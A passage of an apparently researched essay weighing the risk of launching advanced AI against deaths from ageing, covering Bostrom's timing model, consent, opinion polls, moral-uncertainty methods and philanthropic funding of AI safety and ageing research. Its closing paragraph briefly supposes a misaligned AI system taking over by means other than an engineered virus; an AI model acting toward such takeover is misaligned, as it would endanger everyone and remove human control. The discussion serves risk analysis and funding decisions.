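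Under the fourth measure in the table, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", a life is more or less complete at about 70, however long people normally live, and later years add little. This would make the best wait considerably longer, because the extra centuries would be worth less and the young would have the most to lose.

Bostrom replies that the full cup argument depends on confusing age with the ill health that now goes with it. Extra years at 85 often bring pain, loneliness and dependence, so people may understandably want fewer of them. But that is no reason to think an 85-year-old with a young body and living friends would gain little from more years.

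He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who would make decisions on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live. When researchers asked the survivors again a year later, they were willing to give up even less time. The study is good evidence against the idea that very old people care little about living longer, although it doesn't show that they would want to live another thousand years.

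The reply refutes the claim that life loses its value at 70, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about fairness, because a 30-year-old killed by a failed AI launch would still have lived far fewer years than an 80-year-old who died waiting.

### Does extinction take more than lives?

When one person dies, others usually carry on what that person cared about. Children grow up, colleagues finish the work and people go on speaking the language. Extinction would end all of this at once. People now alive care about these things, so the loss counts even on the person-affecting view.

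The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects many people to feel that much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose its point. If he is right, people depend on the survival of others more than they usually notice.

On the other hand, deaths from ageing leave people to grieve, often for years, while extinction would leave nobody to grieve. If only experiences matter, eight billion deaths over several decades could be worse in this respect than eight billion at once. Most people would find that a strange reason to prefer extinction, which suggests that they care about more than grief.

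Suppose the end of someone's family, work and culture would be half as bad for them as their own death. Extinction would then be one and a half times as bad for them as their own death. At current death rates, a year's delay would have to cut a low extinction risk by about 0.5 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of the 0.7 needed if only their own death counted. This supports more caution, but the effect is much smaller than that of counting future generations.

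Curran gives less weight to a risk that everyone shares because it will probably harm nobody. But extinction is worse than separate deaths because everyone would die together, which makes her conclusion harder to accept.

### Who may accept the risk?

Launching advanced AI could be in most people's interests and still be wrong if nobody had asked them. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi reaching a drawbridge that is starting to lift. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the passenger, two close relatives and the driver. Any sensible passenger would refuse, and it would be worse if the driver jumped without asking.

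*Full speed ahead!* criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. It concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but argues that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. It also rejects the idea that people are confused about their own interests and would want the gamble if they understood it. It opposes imposing a large risk of death on people to give them longer lives, though it does not oppose all paternalism.

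In the taxi, unlike in the choice about AI, everyone will be safe if they wait. Suppose one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the other side of the bridge. Waiting puts his life at risk, and a rule that requires the others to agree lets them leave him to die. People who are old or terminally ill are a minority, and nobody asks for their consent to a delay, so requiring majority consent could let the others leave them to die too.

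A defender of consent can answer that nobody has a right to be saved at any risk to others. A surgeon may not save one patient by exposing five other people to a 1% risk of death without asking them. This is a good answer when the risk is large, but people constantly impose small risks on each other without permission. Ambulances sometimes hit pedestrians, and Francis estimates very roughly that air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems kills 100 to 330 people a year. Consent therefore matters most when the risk from AI is high, which is also when waiting is most likely to be in people's own interests.

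Surgery can be limited to patients who consent, but launching advanced AI would affect everyone, so a majority vote would not fully protect those who refuse. If 60% of people voted to launch, the other 40% would face the same risk of death. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15 and could not give informed consent, although children have the most to gain from waiting.

Consent would also have to be informed, which is difficult when experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred. One option would be to ask people in advance how much risk they would accept, and let independent evaluators judge when a system's risk was low enough. Asking need not cause much delay, because safety work could continue in the meantime.

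### What people say they want

Polls show broad support for caution in the United States. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules, and 9% chose faster development.

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. That October, the institute also organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and "strong public buy-in".

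These results suggest that developers could not assume consent, even in the country where many of the leading companies are based. But they do not show how much risk people would accept. Neither question gave a probability of disaster or mentioned that a delay might lead to deaths, and "proven safe" sounds as if it has no downside. A better question would describe both outcomes, for example by offering a choice between a 2% chance that everyone dies now and a 1% chance after a year's delay, during which tens of millions die of ageing. People might still prefer to wait, but their answers would take into account both the risk from AI and the deaths during the delay.

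The promised benefit may also appeal to fewer people than Bostrom assumes. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let people live to at least 120. 38% said yes and 56% said no, although 68% thought that most other people would. Pew did not tell them that their bodies would stay youthful, so some who said no may have been imagining decades of frailty. Anyone who would not want the extra years even in a youthful body would have little reason to accept a risk of extinction to get them.

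## How can priorities be set when the methods disagree?

Hardly anyone is certain which moral view is right. Suppose a foundation's director has 60% confidence in a person-affecting view and 40% in an impersonal view, which also counts people who may come to exist. The foundation has $1 billion to spend on ageing research or AI safety.

Suppose also that ageing research costs $42 per year of life, the lowest estimate described earlier, and that $1 billion of AI safety work cuts extinction risk by 1 in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill guessed. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each, the money buys the following numbers of years of life.

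| Use of $1 billion | Years gained, person-affecting view | Years gained, impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing research | 24 million | 24 million |
| AI safety | 3.3 million | 10 trillion |

### Following the likeliest view

The director could act on the view that seems most likely to be true and spend everything on ageing research. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result depends on how finely someone divides the theories. The director might give 30% to a person-affecting view that counts every year of life equally and 30% to one that gives extra weight to people who are badly off. The impersonal view, at 40%, would then be the most likely single view, and all the money would go to AI safety, even though the director would still be 60% confident that only existing people count.

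This rule also ignores how much is at stake. It would favour ageing research even if the two options were almost equally good on the person-affecting view.

### Weighting each view by its stakes

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule that takes the stakes into account. It multiplies the value each theory gives an option by one's confidence in that theory, and adds up the results. AI safety then scores

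0.6 × 3.3 million + 0.4 × 10 trillion ≈ 4 trillion,

and ageing research scores 24 million. AI safety wins by a factor of about 170,000. It would still win if the director's confidence in the impersonal view were only one in 400,000, so the 60% confidence in the other view makes no practical difference.

Newberry and Ord call this problem fanaticism, because a theory that hardly anyone believes can determine the decision if the stakes under that theory are high enough. Their example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person.

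The ranking depends heavily on how many future lives we expect, however. In Thorstad's pessimistic case, with 40 billion future lives, AI safety gains 43 million years on the impersonal view. Its weighted score is then about 19 million, lower than that of ageing research.

The rule also needs a common scale. The calculation assumes that a year of life matters equally on both views, which is natural because they agree about the value of saving someone now alive. But philosophers have no accepted way to compare values across moral theories, and some doubt that it is possible.

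One solution is to give each theory an equal say by scoring its best option 1 and its worst 0. Ageing research then scores 0.6 overall and AI safety 0.4. But suppose someone adds a third project, which would shorten living people's lives by a total of 100 million years and is the worst option on both views. On the person-affecting view, AI safety now scores 0.83 instead of 0, because it is so much better than the new project. Its overall score rises to 0.9, and it beats ageing research. Adding a project nobody would choose should not change the ranking of the other two.

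### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009) suggested a different approach, which he described as a kind of metaphor: an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. In the example, 60 delegates represent people now alive and 40 represent the impersonal view.

Under majority voting, the 60 would always win. Newberry and Ord therefore propose a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Ageing research would have a 60% chance of receiving the whole $1 billion. Since neither group could be sure of winning, both would have reason to negotiate before the vote.

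A 60:40 split of the money would probably suit both groups better than the lottery. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky guesses that in causes like AI safety, giving ten times as much money does only about twice as much good. If so, the good done is proportional to the money raised to the power 0.3. Spending 60% of the budget on ageing research would then achieve 86% of what the whole budget would, and spending 40% on AI safety would achieve 76%. The lottery would achieve only 60% and 40% on average.

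Delegates can also trade votes on one decision for votes on another. A somewhat longer wait for superintelligence does little harm to people now alive, so delegates for the person-affecting view could accept it in return for more ageing research, which might save some of the people who would otherwise die during the wait.

But the parliament can reach almost any result, depending on the voting rule and the options on the agenda. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) argue in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that the idea is too vague to show how a parliament would behave, and they try to make it precise with bargaining theory. In a single choice between two options, the lottery also gives the impersonal view the same 40% chance of winning whether the future holds 10¹⁶ lives or a few billion. Leaving the decision to chance when the delegates cannot agree may be tolerable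 for a grant, but few people would want to decide by lottery whether to launch superintelligence.

### Dividing a budget between worldviews

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, splits its budget. Karnofsky, its former chief executive, calls this worldview diversification. He uses "worldview" to mean a combination of moral beliefs and debatable judgements about facts and evidence.

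His main argument relies on diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good when spent on the best one and 1 unit when spent on any of the others. Splitting the budget equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units. If spending ten times as much on the best one only doubles the good it does, giving it the whole budget achieves 10 units.

Karnofsky accepts that this argument fails if one worldview's opportunities are better by orders of magnitude. In the foundation's case, the gap is a factor of 170,000, which no plausible diminishing returns could overcome. He also argues from fairness. If people with different values did not know which of them would end up rich, they might agree that whoever did would spend some money on everyone's causes. The rich person would achieve perhaps half as much for their own cause, but everyone else would gain far more.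 One reply is that future generations have the most to lose from this agreement and cannot negotiate it.

If the foundation gives 60% of its $1 billion to ageing research and 40% to AI safety, the ageing research gains 14 million years of life and the safety work lowers extinction risk by 1 in 250,000. The split stays the same however many future lives are counted, so the impersonal view no longer determines the whole allocation. But on that view, the director has given up 6 trillion expected years of life to gain 14 million.

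The shares are also hard to justify. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposes setting them by confidence in each worldview, the value at stake and fairness agreements, but someone still has to decide how much each of these counts. With fixed shares, a foundation may turn down a cheap way to save lives in one part of its budget while paying more per life in another.

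Splitting money between the two fields makes most sense for a funder large enough to run into diminishing returns. A person giving $1,000 will hardly affect the returns in either field, and other donors already fund both.

### Where the money goes now

The US government spends far more on research into the diseases of ageing than on research into ageing itself. *Realigning for Impact* (2026), by the longevity research lobbying group A4LI, reports that the National Institute on Aging's Division of Aging Biology receives $346 million a year, 0.7% of the National Institutes of Health's $48.7 billion. The National Cancer Institute receives $7.2 billion, and dementia research at the National Institute on Aging receives $3.7 billion. Some researchers at the disease institutes study how ageing causes disease, but the budget counts their work as disease research, so nobody knows how much is spent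 on ageing research in total.

A4LI argues that the biology of ageing should get 3% to 5% of the budget. Its formula gives 30% of the weight to whether research addresses a common cause of many diseases, which favours ageing research from the start.

*Longevity Part 1*, a report by the investment firm Social Capital, estimates that the world spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year on the biology of ageing, out of at least $350 billion on all biomedical research. Private investment is harder to total because companies disclose it selectively and "longevity company" is loosely defined. In 2017, Coefficient Giving knew of companies with about $1 billion between them. Altos Labs, which works on cellular reprogramming, started in 2022 with $3 billion. Philanthropy is much smaller. Impetus Grants, a fund for ageing research, has given out $34 million in total.

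Funding for AI safety has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists funders whose estimated giving totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give through each other.

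Philanthropists will spend about as much on AI safety in 2026 as the world spends on the biology of ageing, by Social Capital's estimate, and more than five times as much as the US Division of Aging Biology spends.

Figures for what governments and companies spend on AI safety are poor. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, some of it from companies and philanthropists. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the British, American and European bodies that test AI as small teams that depend on outside experts. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives very rough guesses for 2025 of $100 million to $200 million from governments and $400 million to $700 million from AI companies. The guesses are rough partly because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell,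 so it is unclear how much of that work to count as safety spending.

### The reasons funders give

In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says the organisation first took up AI safety because a low probability of a very big outcome justified the attention. The reasons it now gives are more urgent, as it thinks AI could transform the world within a few years and wants safety organisations to grow before a wave of new donations arrives.

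Coefficient Giving is also spending faster on global health. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that advanced AI, if developed safely, could make the world so much richer that people would need less help later. Coefficient Giving now funds health work that saves a year of healthy life for $100 or less. Ageing research would be well under that limit at $42 per year of healthy life, but far over it at $1,050.

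Open Philanthropy has funded some ageing research, including a $5 million grant in 2017 to Irina Conboy's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Its science advisers found the laboratory's plans the most promising in the field. But in Open Philanthropy's 2017 review of the field, Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer, gave at least a 93% chance that by 2067 no treatments would be known to add 25 years to the lives of healthy adults. The forecast did not apply if something like advanced AI greatly sped up science.

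That exception matters to donors today. If AI is about to speed up medicine, a 30-year research programme loses much of its value, because AI may overtake it. Existing treatments become more valuable, since they could keep people alive until better ones arrive.

### Crowded fields

On Karnofsky's guess, the value of the next dollar is proportional to

(money already being spent)^(−0.7).

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has roughly tripled in a year, so an extra dollar would now do a little less than half as much good as it would have a year ago. Returns could fall much further. Smith reports an estimate that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, enough for about $40 billion of giving a year. If 5% of that giving went to AI safety, the field's philanthropic funding would double.

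But the formula assumes the opportunities stay the same. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes that more capable models have made it easier to do useful safety experiments, which raises the value of the next dollar. Greater danger would raise it too. A crowded field can still be the best place to give if the problem has grown faster than the funding.

AI safety also lacks people more than money. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that without enough grantmakers the money usually remains unspent. A capable person who joins the field may therefore add more to AI safety than another donor could.

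Some ageing research is held up by a lack of money. The TAME trial of metformin, for example, has a design and willing scientists but lacks about $50 million, which is less than 3% of what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

Ranking the two fields in a single list makes them seem to compete more than they do. Most cell biologists could not easily switch to AI safety, and a health agency cannot spend its budget on testing AI systems. But Berger acknowledges that Coefficient Giving faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", and a student who could go into either field also has to choose.

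### Work that serves both aims

AI safety research can also reduce deaths from ageing. In the main example from Bostrom's timing model, with a starting risk of 50%, doubling the speed of safety research would shorten the best delay before launching advanced AI from 9.4 to 7.5 years, so fewer people would die waiting. It would also lower the risk of extinction at launch from 19% to 10%. The argument fails if extra money does not speed up the research, or if developers use better safety methods to justify launching too early.

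Ageing research that does not depend on superintelligence can also lower the risk from AI, because people who expect to live longer have less reason to hurry. If treatments that halved death rates raised average remaining life from 40 to 48 years, the best wait in the same model would grow from 9.4 to 10.9 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 16%. That would mean over 200 million fewer expected deaths, but only if the treatments reach most people in time and developers wait longer, which a company racing its rivals might not do.

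Better measures of ageing could bring treatments for it sooner. ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, is spending up to $144 million over five years to find early signs of later ill health and use them to speed up trials. If these signs don't predict how long people stay healthy, researchers will still have to run long trials.

Specialised AI for biology could speed up the search for drugs without general AI. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* reports that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative plans to spend more than $10 billion over a decade on biomedical research that uses AI. Such tools could help reduce deaths from ageing without adding to the risk from AI, unless they help people design dangerous viruses, or building them trains researchers and pays for chips that speed up general AI. Developers can restrict access to the most dangerous biological data and models, though that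 may slow useful research too.

Defences against pandemics may be easier for both sides to support. Cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines would protect old people from ordinary infections and everyone from an engineered virus, whether or not AI had helped to make it. Coefficient Giving's grants for biosecurity rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. But vaccines would not stop a misaligned AI system from taking over by means other than a virus, and protective equipment stored for a catastrophe does nothing for old people in the meantime.
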